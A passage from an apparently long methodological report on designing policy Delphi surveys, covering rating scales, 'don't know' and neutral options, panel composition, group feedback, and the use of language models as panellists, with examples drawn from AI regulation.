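Turoff left the neutral answer off his scales but always allowed "No Judgment". He thought a neutral position offered very little information in a policy debate, and he wanted panellists to think an issue through until they could take a side. More of them would then have to argue for or against, and those arguments were one of the main results he wanted. He acknowledged that omitting the neutral answer sometimes upset people who saw consensus as the only valid aim of a Delphi.

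He also thought abstentions were useful. If only a few panellists felt able to judge an item, he wanted the organisers to ask for more comments and, if possible, delay the second vote until everybody had read them.

However, if the midpoint is removed, some respondents who would have chosen it may not answer at all. *Item nonresponse and the 10 point response scale in telephone surveys* found far more missing answers on scales from 1 to 10, which have no true midpoint, than on scales that have one. On Turoff's scales, some panellists with a considered middle view will presumably choose "No Judgment", and the organisers may assume they are uninformed.

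Turoff regarded four kinds of rating as the minimum for evaluating a policy. He defined each answer so that panellists would distinguish "important" from "very important", for example, in roughly the same way. The table gives shortened versions of his definitions.

| Scale | Highest answer | Second answer | Third answer | Lowest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Very desirable: justifiable on its own merit | Desirable: justifiable together with other items | Undesirable: justifiable only as a by-product of something very desirable | Very undesirable: extremely harmful, not justifiable |
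| Feasibility | Definitely feasible: no research needed, no political roadblocks, acceptable to the public | Possibly feasible: some research or political preparation needed | Possibly unfeasible: some signs that it won't work | Definitely unfeasible: unworkable |
| Importance | Very important: must be resolved | Important: matters once other items have been dealt with | Slightly important: not a determining factor | Unimportant: drop it |
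| Confidence | Certain: low risk of being wrong | Reliable: some risk, but good enough for a decision | Risky: not enough for a decision on its own | Unreliable: no use for a decision |

A policy option needs at least the ratings for desirability and feasibility, because a single agreement rating mixes the two. For example, a panellist might think that a treaty capping the computing power a company may use in one training run is the best policy available, but also believe that the US and China will never sign it. If she is asked only whether she agrees, she could say yes because she wants the treaty, say no because she thinks campaigning for it would waste time, or choose the midpoint because she can't decide which the question is about. With two ratings, she can answer "very desirable" and "definitely unfeasible".

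Turoff expected a fair number of such mismatches and welcomed them, since they tend to start discussions and produce new options. For example, another panellist might propose a treaty that could start without China. Mismatches in the other direction deserve attention too, because a policy the panel finds harmful but easy to introduce may well happen. Canada's Department of Public Works used both ratings in a Delphi on allocating office space to civil servants. One suggestion was to base the space on people's function instead of their salary.

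Panellists use the importance and confidence scales to rate arguments about an option. A panellist may be sure that licences would not drive AI companies out of Europe, yet rate the argument that they would as very important because ministers believe it. Turoff advised against asking for more than two ratings of any one item. Once the panel has identified the options that matter, the organisers can ask more about them, such as how probable an outcome would be if a government took certain steps.

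His definitions also have problems. Both of the favourable answers on the desirability scale specify "little or no negative effect", so a panellist who expects licences to do a lot of good and a lot of harm has no accurate answer. "Definitely feasible" combines technical, political and public obstacles. A register of data centres would need no research but might have powerful opponents, and the organisers couldn't tell from a low rating which obstacle the panel had in mind. One remedy is to define the scale again for each question, as a Canadian Delphi on genetic counselling tended to do, which also gave respondents less to remember.

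Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee that panellists will judge them independently. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) found in *Desirability bias in foresight* that Delphi panellists tended to give higher probabilities to developments they wanted. Wishful thinking is the obvious explanation but not the only one. Engineers who work on a technology may both want it and know more about its progress, and some people may come to like whatever they expect to happen.

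Whatever the cause, this makes a panel's forecast depend on who is on it. Suppose supporters of licences put the chance of their introduction by 2030 at 60%, and opponents put it at 20%. A panel of 15 supporters and five opponents would give an average of 50%, and one with those numbers reversed would give 30%. Organisers who have asked for both ratings can at least see this and report the two groups' forecasts separately. They should do the same for feasibility, which is partly a forecast.

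### What happens when a survey offers "don't know"

Most of the evidence on these options comes from surveys of the public that randomly assign people different versions of a question. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. One version also offered the option of not having enough information to say. Schuman and Presser first reported this experiment, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) describes both the original and its repetition in 1982. "Don't know" answers rose from 6.8% on the standard version to 29.0% on the version with the added option in 1974, and from 3.8% to 14.4% in 1982.

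The balance among people with an opinion hardly changed. In 1974, about 84% of them on the standard version said the courts were not harsh enough, compared with 85% on the other version. Among everyone asked, however, the share was 78% on the standard version and 60% on the other. With a 75% threshold, a Delphi team using the second version could have reported consensus or no consensus, depending on whether it counted the people who declined to judge.

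Pew Research Center found that, on some questions, a "don't know" option draws people mainly from the moderate answers. Without it, 34% of Americans said they had some confidence in the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. That share dropped by 14 percentage points when Pew let people say that they had never heard of him. Organisers of policy surveys usually count "somewhat agree" as agreement, but some people who choose it may know very little about the proposal.

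The option may also attract people who do have opinions. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. "No opinion" was most popular among people with the least education, those who answered secretly instead of aloud, and those who put little effort into their answers. People also chose it more often late in a survey. Offering the option didn't make the remaining answers better, for example more consistent over time, as it should have if it mainly removed empty answers. Krosnick and colleagues therefore think it encourages some people to satisfice, or settle for an easy answer instead of working out what they think.

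Many survey organisations followed this advice and stopped offering the option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the option again in an online experiment with 4,810 Americans. Participants said whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and a randomly chosen group could also answer "don't know". On some issues the option shifted estimates of public support, generally by one to three percentage points. It had larger effects on the estimated differences between social groups, but mainly on issues that require more knowledge. People who had the option and still gave an opinion were also surer of their opinion.

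One participant answered "don't know" to a question about the federal estate tax and was later asked the same question without that option. The participant wrote to Elkjær and Wlezien that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". A panellist in a policy Delphi may face dozens of technical proposals, and so is more often in this position than someone answering questions about abortion or the minimum wage.

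### What "neither agree nor disagree" conceals

Experiments since the 1940s have found that more people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Comparing surveys with and without this option can't show why. The additional people who choose it may be neutral, may have an opinion they don't make the effort to work out, or may have no opinion.

Sturgis and colleagues (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, asked survey respondents what they meant by a neutral answer. In spring 2008, interviewers questioned 3,113 people in Britain, asking each one of three questions: whether they were satisfied with the European Commission, whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) food outweighed the dangers, or whether it was important for Britain to lead in nanotechnology. Interviewers then asked anyone who chose "neither" whether they had no opinion or one that was "right in the middle".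 People who rejected both descriptions explained their answer in their own words.

| Question | Share who chose "neither" | Of these, no opinion | Of these, truly neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% | 79% | 18% |
| GM food | 27% | 69% | 26% |
| Nanotechnology | 12% | 84% | 13% |

Reclassifying these people changed the differences between groups as well as the totals. Men and people interested in politics at first seemed significantly more favourable to the European Commission than others, but these differences were no longer significant after Sturgis and colleagues moved the hidden "don't knows" out of the middle category.

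Offering "don't know" as well did not solve the problem when Sturgis and colleagues tried it on a fresh sample of 2,084 people. For the question about the European Commission, explicit "don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31%, but "neither" answers fell only from 25% to 24%. The additional "don't know" answers came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied.

Sturgis and colleagues think that people choose "neither" to avoid admitting ignorance. On a question about the European Commission, 46% of those who chose "neither" but meant "don't know" said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who openly answered "don't know". If people chose "neither" out of laziness, we would expect them to be less interested in politics than those who admitted they didn't know.

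They recommend keeping a midpoint for the minority who are really neutral, and asking those who choose it what they meant. This conflicts with Turoff's rule, as does an experiment they discuss, in which Malhotra and colleagues (2009) asked people at the midpoint which way they leaned. Using these leanings did not make the measurements more valid, so pressing people to take a side may reveal little about what they believe. Turoff could reply that he wanted arguments, and that someone who has to pick a side may argue well for it without firmly believing it.

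### Whether experts answer like the public

Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics and expect fewer hidden "don't knows" on familiar ones. Someone who works on AI policy should have more opinions about it and fewer "don't knows" to hide.

But few policy surveys stay within anyone's speciality. A questionnaire on AI may cover chip exports, copyright and hospital liability, and each panellist is a layperson on much of it. Only 34 of Saeri and colleagues' 272 panellists chose to rate environmental harm. If a rating had been compulsory, the other 238 would have had to give one whether or not they had a basis for it, and many would probably have chosen one near the middle.

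Experts may also find it more embarrassing to admit ignorance, since the organisers recruited them for what they know, but anonymity reduces that embarrassment because they have no interviewer to impress. The results from Krosnick and colleagues also point both ways for a Delphi. Experts are highly educated, which should make "no opinion" less tempting, but they answer in private and often face long questionnaires, which should make it more tempting. In policy surveys, panellists who rate a statement usually have to write a reason, so abstaining is the quickest way to finish if it doesn't require one.

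### How the number of points changes the consensus

Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021), in *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, compared two rating scales in a three-round Delphi on the outcomes that studies of pelvic girdle pain should measure. They randomly assigned 205 clinicians, researchers, patients and policy makers to a five-point or a nine-point scale. After three rounds, 24 outcomes had reached consensus on the five-point scale and 11 on the nine-point scale.

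*Delphi procedure in core outcome set development* (De Meyer et al., 2019) compared a three-point rating scale with a nine-point scale in the first round of a Delphi on skin damage from incontinence. The 57 participants rated 58 outcomes. This time the longer scale produced more agreement, with 24 outcomes rated "critical" compared with 13 on the three-point scale.

Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, had 87 patients waiting for a knee replacement each rate 19 possible goals of the operation on all three scales. The patients received no feedback, so the study was not a Delphi. The table shows how many goals passed each threshold in the first of two surveys.

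| Share of patients required | Three-point scale: "main goal" | Five-point scale: "very important" | Nine-point scale: 7, 8 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| More than 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| More than 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| More than 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

The level of consensus in these studies more likely depends on how demanding the qualifying answers are than on the length of the scale. Lange and colleagues counted only the top answer on their five-point scale, and that scale was the strictest. Remus and colleagues counted the top two answers on their five-point scale and the top three on their nine-point scale, and the five-point scale was more lenient. The studies don't show that longer scales produce more or less consensus.

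The labels given to the answers also affect the reported consensus. Lange and colleagues counted answers in the top third of both the three-point and the nine-point scale, but four goals passed the 90% threshold on the three-point scale and 11 on the nine-point scale. They had told patients that a "main goal" was something without which the operation would be a failure, whereas ratings of 7 to 9 just meant "important".

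Remus and colleagues labelled the midpoint "unsure unimportant or important", and some participants said they didn't understand it. They suspect that this confusion pushed people to either side and inflated the number of "important" ratings, especially on the five-point scale. The scoring supports this, since one step up from the middle is a 4 on the five-point scale, which counted as important, but a 6 on the nine-point scale, which did not.

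The effect on the final decision was smaller. At a face-to-face meeting afterwards, participants chose five outcomes. All five had reached consensus on the five-point scale, and four had also reached it on the nine-point scale. Policy surveys often have no such meeting, and the published result is the list of consensus statements.

Answers on longer scales are also less consistent. When the knee patients answered again within two weeks, their answers matched 88.5% of the time on the three-point scale and 67.8% of the time on the nine-point scale. Some answers could therefore change between Delphi rounds even if nobody had read the feedback.

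### Two expert polls with separate answers

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago polls a panel of academic economists on policy questions, including some about AI, but does not use the Delphi method. The economists can choose "uncertain", which lies between "agree" and "disagree" on the scale, or "no opinion", which is outside it. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and the centre publishes the results both with and without weighting by confidence.

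In an invented example of confidence weighting, five economists rate the statement that AI will add at least one percentage point to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Two agree (confidence 9 and 8), one disagrees (3) and two are uncertain (8 and 2). The unweighted agreement share is 2 of 5, or 40%. The weighted share is the total confidence of those who agree divided by the total confidence of all five, or (9 + 8) / (9 + 8 + 3 + 8 + 2) = 17/30, about 57%.

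The confidence rating also helps to interpret "uncertain". An economist who chooses it with a confidence of 8 probably means that the evidence doesn't settle the question, while one with a confidence of 2 may not have followed the evidence. But the economists set their own weights, so a self-assured one counts for more than a modest one who knows just as much.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a one-round poll on what companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from such companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements on a five-point scale of agreement with a midpoint, or could choose a separate "I don't know". The poll found strong support for many measures in 2023. For example, 98% agreed that the companies should assess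 risks before releasing a model.

"I don't know" has no numerical value on such a scale, so it can't enter an average rating, and treating it as neutral would distort the result. Suppose 30 people strongly agree with a statement, scored as 2, and 20 answer "I don't know". The average among those who gave a rating is 2, the highest possible, but it would fall to 1.2 if the organisers scored the other 20 as 0. Neither average is much use unless the reader also learns that 20 of the 50 answered "I don't know".

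### A recommended format and the case against it

A question about a policy could look like this:

- **Statement:** From 2029, the EU should license training runs above 10²⁶ operations.
- **On balance, how desirable is this?** Very desirable, desirable, undesirable, very undesirable, or "I have weighed the arguments and they balance".
- **How feasible is it by 2029?** Definitely feasible, possibly feasible, possibly unfeasible or definitely unfeasible.
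- **No judgment, because:** it is outside my field, I don't have enough information, the statement is unclear, or I'd rather not say.
- **Main reason for your answer:** one sentence, whichever answer you chose.

Panellists can decline one rating and still give the other. Those who say that the arguments balance have to name the strongest argument on each side. This keeps the neutral answer that Sturgis and colleagues want for people who really are neutral, and still produces the arguments that Turoff wanted. The words "on balance" allow for a policy with both large benefits and large drawbacks. For a forecast, panellists give a percentage instead of these ratings, with the same list of reasons for giving no judgment.

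Asking about desirability also avoids the agree-disagree format, which can inflate support. The General Social Survey tested this in 1974 with the claim that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. Schuman and Scott report that 47% agreed with the claim, but only 33% chose it when they could also answer that men and women are equally suited or that women are better suited. In 1982 the figures were 38% and 24%.

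The best argument against the format is that it loses answers, which matters more in a small panel. If five of 20 panellists decline to judge a statement, each of the others moves the result by almost seven percentage points instead of five. The five are also unlikely to be a random selection. Careful specialists may abstain outside their own field while confident generalists rate everything, so the result would lean towards the generalists' views. Krosnick and colleagues would add that some of those who abstained had a usable opinion. A conventional five-point scale keeps all 20 answers, takes less time and allows comparison with earlier surveys.

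This argument is strong when all the panellists know the subject and the organisers want a single estimate from them. It is weaker for a policy Delphi that covers many subjects, because some of the midpoint ratings that a conventional scale preserves are probably abstentions. Organisers who prefer the five-point scale can still use the follow-up question from Sturgis and colleagues, which an online questionnaire can show only to people who choose the midpoint.

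## Choosing the panel and framing statements for stakeholders

The result barely changes if one labour lawyer declines to rate a statement about chips, but it may change a great deal if most of the panellists are labour lawyers, and better answer options won't help. Stakeholders can influence a reported consensus in four ways: who is invited and replies, who would have to act or pay under a statement, whether panellists answer for themselves or for an employer, and whose answers they see between rounds.

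### How the mix of panellists sets the percentage

Suppose 90% of civil society panellists and 30% of industry panellists agree that the EU should license the largest AI training runs. A panel of 80 people from civil society and 20 from industry will report 78% agreement (72 + 6). A panel with 50 people from each will report 60% (45 + 15). The level of agreement within each group is the same in both panels, but with a 75% threshold only the first panel reaches consensus.

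If civil society makes up a share *w* of the panel, the agreement share is 30 + 60*w* percent. The 60 is the gap between the two groups' agreement shares, so moving ten percentage points of the panel from one group to the other shifts the result by six points. If the gap were only ten points, the same move would shift the result by one point. Organisers therefore need each group's agreement share to know for which statements the panel's balance matters.

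A balanced list of invitations may still produce a lopsided panel. If organisers invite 50 people from each group, and 40% of civil society but only 10% of industry replies, the panel has 20 people from civil society and five from industry, which is the 80:20 mix again. Ojanen and colleagues' survey on European AI policy ended up short of industry respondents. The few who do reply may also be unusual, perhaps because they favour regulation more than their colleagues do.

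Weighting the two groups equally would give 60% however many panellists each group has, but *The COMET Handbook* notes that it is difficult to know which weights to use and that no guidance exists. Equal weights also depend on how the organisers list the groups. If they count trade unions and consumer organisations separately, and 90% of each agree, the weighted result rises from 60% to 70%. In a small panel, weighting can give a few people a lot of influence. With 16 panellists from civil society and four from industry, one industry panellist who switches sides moves the weighted result by 12.5 points, while one from civil society moves it by about three.

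*Evaluation of interventions for informed consent for randomised controlled trials (ELICIT)*, a protocol for a health Delphi, counts every participant equally and allows separate analysis of each group. This is probably the best default for a policy survey too, as long as the organisers publish each group's results.

Sorting panellists by field can hide what they have in common. In 1968 the National Industrial Conference Board, an American business research organisation, asked 70 people from eight fields about the nation's main concerns. Only four panellists came from international security, yet international affairs ranked second, so the number of panellists from each field didn't dictate the ranking. But the vast majority of the panel were chief executives or directors. Turoff saw some correspondence between their priorities, which included law and order, and the themes of the Republican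 presidential campaign that followed. This may only reflect what worried Americans in general that year. A second panel of teachers and union officials could have shown whether people outside senior management had the same priorities.

### Schneider's measure of polarisation

Turoff suggests keeping track of subgroups to check whether a split follows people's affiliations or backgrounds. He describes a measure by J. B. Schneider, who used a policy Delphi to study highway planning around Seattle. For each statement, the organisers calculate every group's average rating, take the absolute difference between each pair of averages, and add up the differences. The invented averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

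| Statement | Industry | Government | Civil society | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should publish the results of their safety tests | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| The EU should keep a public register of large data centres | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| The EU should license the largest training runs | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 + 1.0 + 2.5 = 5.0 |

The measure ranks statements by how far apart the groups are, so organisers with time to explore only one disagreement would choose licensing. The measure can't detect splits within a group, so it can't distinguish between everyone being indifferent to the register and half of each group loving it while the other half hates it.

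With three groups, the sum is always twice the distance between the highest and lowest averages, so the middle group's average has no effect on it. If the government average on licensing fell from 3.5 to 2.1, officials would have moved from the middle to industry's side, but the score would still be 5.0. Organisers should look at the averages as well as the score.

The score also grows with the number of groups. If the organisers split industry into chip makers and software companies, and both average 2.0, the score for licensing rises from 5.0 to 9.0. Dividing by the number of pairs mostly removes this effect, giving 1.67 for three groups and 1.5 for four. Turoff notes a similar problem when organisers apply the measure to individuals instead of groups. If 20 people split evenly between ratings of 1 and 5, the sum is 400, but if only ten vote and split evenly, it is 100. A statement on which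 many panellists choose "no judgment" would therefore look less polarised than it is.

### An open invitation across Latin America

Some organisers let panellists largely select themselves. Between April 2006 and September 2007, the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (CEPAL in Spanish) ran a Delphi on the region's priorities for digital technology. It was meant to inform the successor to eLAC2007, the regional action plan for 2005 to 2007. In *Del eLAC2007 hacia el eLAC2010*, a set of slides for a meeting of agencies, Hilbert, Jordan and Othmer (2007) asked whether a small group of experts or a wider group should define such policies, and labelled them technocratic and democratic options respectively.

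CEPAL chose the wider group. According to CEPAL's *Newsletter N° 3 Sociedad de la Información* (2007), it sent open invitations that recipients could forward, and 13 regional institutions spread the online questionnaires through their mailing lists and websites. LACNIC (2006), the region's internet address registry, circulated one such notice.

| Round | Format | Contributions | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
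| April to June 2006 | Online | 155 | Rate the 30 priority areas of the existing plan and suggest others |
| October to December 2006 | Online | 501 | Rate 47 areas |
| March to May 2007 | Interviews | 116 | Turn the leading areas into specific targets |
| July to August 2007 | Online | 618 | Rate 100 possible targets |
| September 2007 | Meeting | 64 | Review the 65 targets that remained |

The total of 1,454 counts contributions, not people, because anyone could take part more than once. At least 346 of the 501 contributors in the second round had not answered the first. A change in results between those rounds could therefore mean that people had reconsidered or just that different people had answered. Hilbert and Othmer explain in *eLAC Policy Priorities Delphi* that they initially designed the exercise as an open-ended opinion poll because the region had no established network of active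 stakeholders.

The private sector supplied 39% of the online contributions, the public sector 25%, academia 24% and civil society 12%. The geographical balance was better. South America, for example, accounted for 69% of contributions and 67% of the region's population. About two-thirds of contributors were men, and 62% had a master's degree or doctorate. CEPAL's only test of expertise was willingness to complete a long questionnaire, and it took the degrees as evidence that this self-selection had worked. But a doctorate in another subject is weak evidence of expertise in digital policy, and a long questionnaire also selects people with spare time or a strong interest in the outcome.

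Seven of the 30 original areas dropped off the priority list, including free and open-source software, internet governance and technology for the environment. Seven others replaced them, including electronic commerce, intellectual property, electronic democracy and citizen participation in policy. With business as the largest group on the panel, one might expect the list to gain electronic commerce and lose open-source software, but not to gain electronic democracy. Only the ratings by sector could show how much the panel's mix of sectors contributed to these changes. If civil society, with 12% of the panel, rated an area one point higher than everyone else did, it would raise the overall average by 0.12 points, compared with 0.25 if it had made up a quarter of the panel.

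CEPAL found the level of consensus surprising, given how much the region's countries differ. The consensus is less surprising if the contributors were more alike than their countries. Highly educated people who hear about a survey through technology and development organisations may well have similar priorities whether they live in Bolivia or Brazil.

Hilbert, Miles and Othmer (2009), in *Foresight tools for participative policy-making in inter-governmental processes in developing countries*, say the exercise showed how a policy Delphi can make public decisions more transparent and accountable. They also stress the value of linking it to established representative institutions. In this case the results went to a regional consultation in Buenos Aires and then to a ministerial conference in San Salvador, where governments would decide. The best defence of such an open panel is that it can supply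 options officials would have missed, and people who answer to voters can reject them, even though its percentages don't represent the region's population.

### Whom the statement asks to act

Even a well-balanced panel may give different answers depending on the addressee. Here are three ways to propose the same measure.

| Wording | What a supporter accepts | Who might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies should have outsiders test their largest models before release | Companies have a duty, but perhaps not a legal one | A company that expects its rivals to skip the tests |
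| Governments should require outside tests of the largest AI models before release | A law, with someone to enforce it | A campaigner who thinks regulators will do what companies want |
| The largest AI models should be tested by outsiders before release | Testing, by whatever means the panellist has in mind | Mainly people who oppose the tests themselves |

The group that bears the burden of a policy won't necessarily object most. A company that already pays for outside tests may prefer a law requiring them, because its competitors would then have to pay too. Organisers can easily misjudge people's reasons if they guess them from the sector those people work in.

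The passive wording probably attracts the most support because it doesn't name an actor. Suppose eight of 20 panellists want companies to arrange the tests voluntarily, seven want a law and five oppose the tests. If everyone who wants tests accepts the passive version, it gets 15 votes, or 75%. If the two groups that want tests reject each other's approach, the version about companies gets 40% and the version about governments 35%. The panel would then have a consensus for testing but no majority for either approach.

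Organisers can test how much the addressee matters by giving each version of a statement to a random half of the panel, but this works poorly in a small Delphi. They would need about 90 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 50% agreement at the usual 5% significance level. With ten people per version, that difference amounts to two people.

A small panel can instead rate the measure first and then choose the actor from a list, as in the University of Delaware's coastal survey. The Canadian Delphi on genetic counselling covered who could, would or should do what. For AI testing, a panellist might answer that governments should run the tests, that only the companies currently could, and that nobody will before an accident. A single rating of "governments should require tests" would leave out most of this answer.

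Organisers may also want to adapt the wording to each group. The protocol *A core outcome set for localised prostate cancer effectiveness trials* provides for phrasing items separately for patients and professionals so that both understand them. This is sensible for medical terms but risky for policies. If industry rates "proportionate licensing" and civil society rates "mandatory licensing", a gap between their answers could come from the adjectives. Giving every group the same text, with technical terms in brackets, avoids the problem.

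### Answering for oneself or for an employer

A policy officer at an AI company might personally favour licences while the company lobbies against them. Unless the organisers specify whose view they want, some panellists will give their own and others their employer's.

Turoff observes that junior staff on committees are unlikely to advocate anything until they have cleared it with their supervisors, which can delay a committee by weeks or stop it from considering a new idea. A policy Delphi lets people explore a position without publicly committing to it. But someone who receives the questionnaire as "the representative of" an organisation may not feel free to depart from its official line. The Delaware survey addressed this by asking respondents for their main concerns "as an individual".

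Suppose ten people from industry take part. Six personally support licences, but only three think their employer would. A report that "60% of industry supports licensing" would mislead a minister who expects the companies to cooperate. A report of 30% would understate how many well-informed insiders support the policy. Organisers who need both facts can ask two questions: "What do you think?" and "What position would your organisation probably take?" The second asks only for a prediction, so panellists can answer it without claiming to speak for their employer.

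The denominator also depends on whether panellists answer as individuals or on behalf of their institutions. Three employees of the same company can contribute three individual judgments, but they represent one institutional position. If the organisers count all three as industry support, a company that encourages its staff to sign up can move the result.

Participants' role in the eLAC Delphi seems to have changed between the online rounds and the final meeting. Anyone interested could fill in the online questionnaires, whereas the meeting brought together representatives of the main public and private bodies and non-governmental organisations. That order makes sense because individuals are freer to propose things and representatives know what their institutions can carry out, but an endorsement at the meeting doesn't mean the same thing as a high rating online.

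### Whose answers panellists see

After the first round, organisers must choose between showing panellists one result for the whole panel and showing separate results for each group. A single figure hides differences between groups and depends on the panel's mix of groups. In the licensing example, industry panellists would learn that either 78% or 60% of "the panel" disagreed with most of them, depending only on who had signed up.

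In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of showing people another group's answers. They ran one trial inside each of three Delphi surveys. Two surveys were about which outcomes studies of colorectal cancer surgery and breast reconstruction should measure, and the third was about what patients should be told before surgery for oesophageal cancer. Patients and health professionals rated each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential).

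For the second round, Brookes and colleagues randomly divided each group in two. One half saw only their own group's results, while the other half saw the results for patients and professionals side by side. Everyone also saw their own earlier scores. About 675 people completed this round. A group kept an item if at least 70% of its members rated it from 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it from 1 to 3. The table shows how often patients and professionals agreed on whether to keep an item.

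| Survey | Agreement after seeing own group only | Agreement after seeing both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

Agreement was higher in all three surveys when people saw both groups' answers. The oesophageal comparison is the least reliable, because it covers 29 items for people who saw one group's results and 51 for those who saw both. Brookes and colleagues also call their statistical tests exploratory, because they could include only the people who had joined the surveys.

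The type of feedback barely affected how often people changed their ratings or by how much. In most groups, participants changed about half of their ratings either way. But it did affect where some ratings ended up. In the colorectal survey, for example, patients initially gave passing blood an average score of 7, while professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only other patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' scores. With a 70% threshold, the item passes in the first group but not in the second.

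Another item from the same survey doesn't fit the conclusion that patients moved toward the professionals. Professionals rated lymph node harvest, the removal of lymph nodes for examination, higher than patients did (8 versus 7), but only 56% of patients who saw the professionals' scores went on to rate it essential, compared with 74% of those who didn't. With just over 40 patients in each half, chance may explain some of these differences. The trials also can't show whether patients who moved had learned something or simply deferred.

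Brookes and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Campbell and colleagues (1999), in which physicians and health care managers judged measures of quality in primary care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback from either their own profession or the whole panel. The type of feedback again affected which measures participants accepted as valid.

Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone each group's results separately, partly because this may improve agreement. In a policy Delphi, a better reason is that panellists learn whose arguments to answer, as when an industry panellist sees that 90% of civil society panellists disagree. However, separate results weaken anonymity in small groups. If only two people represent industry, each can work out the other's rating from the average, so organisers may have to merge small groups or show their reasons without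 their ratings.

### Mixed panels against specialised ones

Speed and Metwally (2025) argue in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* that varied panels tend to settle on a lowest common denominator and sideline valuable minority insights. They prefer small panels of very experienced people. In their two surveys on exercise training, panels of six senior experts reached consensus on more than 90% of the content, and new kinds of reasoning stopped appearing before the organisers reached the sixth expert.

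That is good evidence that six coaches and academics can cover what senior coaches and academics think about training. But panellists with similar jobs soon run out of new reasons, so the evidence doesn't show that six people could cover the disputes over AI regulation, where a seventh from a trade union might raise an objection that none of the others had considered.

Choosing a demographically diverse panel may not improve forecasts much. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* describes surveys and simulations by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett. They found that small crowds can be wiser than individuals, but that the crowd's demographic diversity matters far less. They also point out that people with similar backgrounds can think quite differently.

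But specialists' forecasts can depend on where they work. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) analysed three surveys and found that experts from public bodies expected costs 14% higher, and those from industry 32% higher, than the remaining experts did. A panel drawn from one kind of employer would have given a biased picture of expert opinion, even on a question about cost.

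The case for mixed panels is strongest when the question is what someone ought to do. Nuclear engineers can estimate how long a waste container will last, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how much risk a village should accept. Parotte and Fallon (2020), reporting on a 2019 Delphi about high-level radioactive waste, call for opening up the debate and organising participation progressively. Klenk and Hickey (2011), in *A virtual and anonymous, deliberative and analytic participation process*, likewise recommend a form of policy Delphi for bringing together differing views and clarifying the values behind them.

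A mixed panel needn't be large. Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that exchanging reasons in groups of up to 19 people overloaded participants or made them lose interest. Turoff advises including informed people from the many sides of an issue, along with a couple of lateral thinkers and devil's advocates. He expects the organisers to know the subject well too, because informed people won't spend their time teaching them the basics. On major public questions he would even invite journalists, so that a leaked proposal is less likely to appear in the press without its context.

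Organisers can also use both kinds of panel. Specialists might estimate what licences would cost and how many companies would need one, and a mixed panel could then judge whether the benefits are worth it. Whoever summarises the estimates for the mixed panel can make licences look cheap or expensive, so the panel should see the range of estimates and the specialists' reasons, and be able to send questions back.

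### Language models as panellists

In 2025 several teams proposed adding language models to Delphi panels or replacing the panellists with them. Speed and Metwally had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the questions from six published consensus documents, mostly on health, using only public sources that predated each study. Its answers matched 95% of the conclusions. They then gave six clinicians and the model the same 20 items on chronic insomnia, and again found 95% agreement on the direction of the answers. The model's reasoning lacked the clinicians' practical experience.

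The first result may overstate the model's ability to reach such conclusions independently, because the model may have seen the published conclusions in training, and telling it which documents to consult doesn't remove what it learned. The new answers from the six clinicians are better evidence, because the model couldn't have read them beforehand. But a model can match experts on insomnia because it has learned from the same medical literature. That is useful for summarising the literature, but no comparable body of findings settles whether the EU should license training runs.

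*PSI-Delphi*, a December 2025 technical report by Khan and Prithula, describes a panel made up entirely of AI models. Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 each rated how strongly six things, including students, data and educational institutions, deserve protection when governments regulate AI in education. The method shows each model the others' anonymous scores and reasons, and repeats this until the scores converge. Khan and Prithula intend it for early scoping and sensitivity analysis, not to replace human expertise or resolve substantive disagreements.

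Convergence between three models is weak evidence for a policy, because they were trained on much of the same text and may have the same gaps. The method also excludes any model that reinterprets the task or widens its scope. This makes the scores easier to compare, but in a policy Delphi a panelist who rejects the question is often worth hearing. A teacher might object that nobody can protect students without protecting their data, so ranking the two makes no sense.

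Adding models to a human panel also changes the percentages. If 12 of 20 people agree with a statement, the agreement share is 60%. Add ten model runs that all return "agree", and it becomes 22 of 30, or 73%, although no additional person supports the policy. However capable the model, the organisers would still be choosing how many of its responses to count. A model doesn't pay for a licence or lose a job because of a policy, and no group has chosen it as a representative.

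Before the vote, organisers could still ask a model to find ambiguous wording or to draft the objections a missing group might raise. They could then ask members of that group what the model got wrong. If organisers also collect ratings from models, they should report those ratings separately and leave them out of the agreement share.

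## Running the rounds: when convergence is persuasion and when it is conformity

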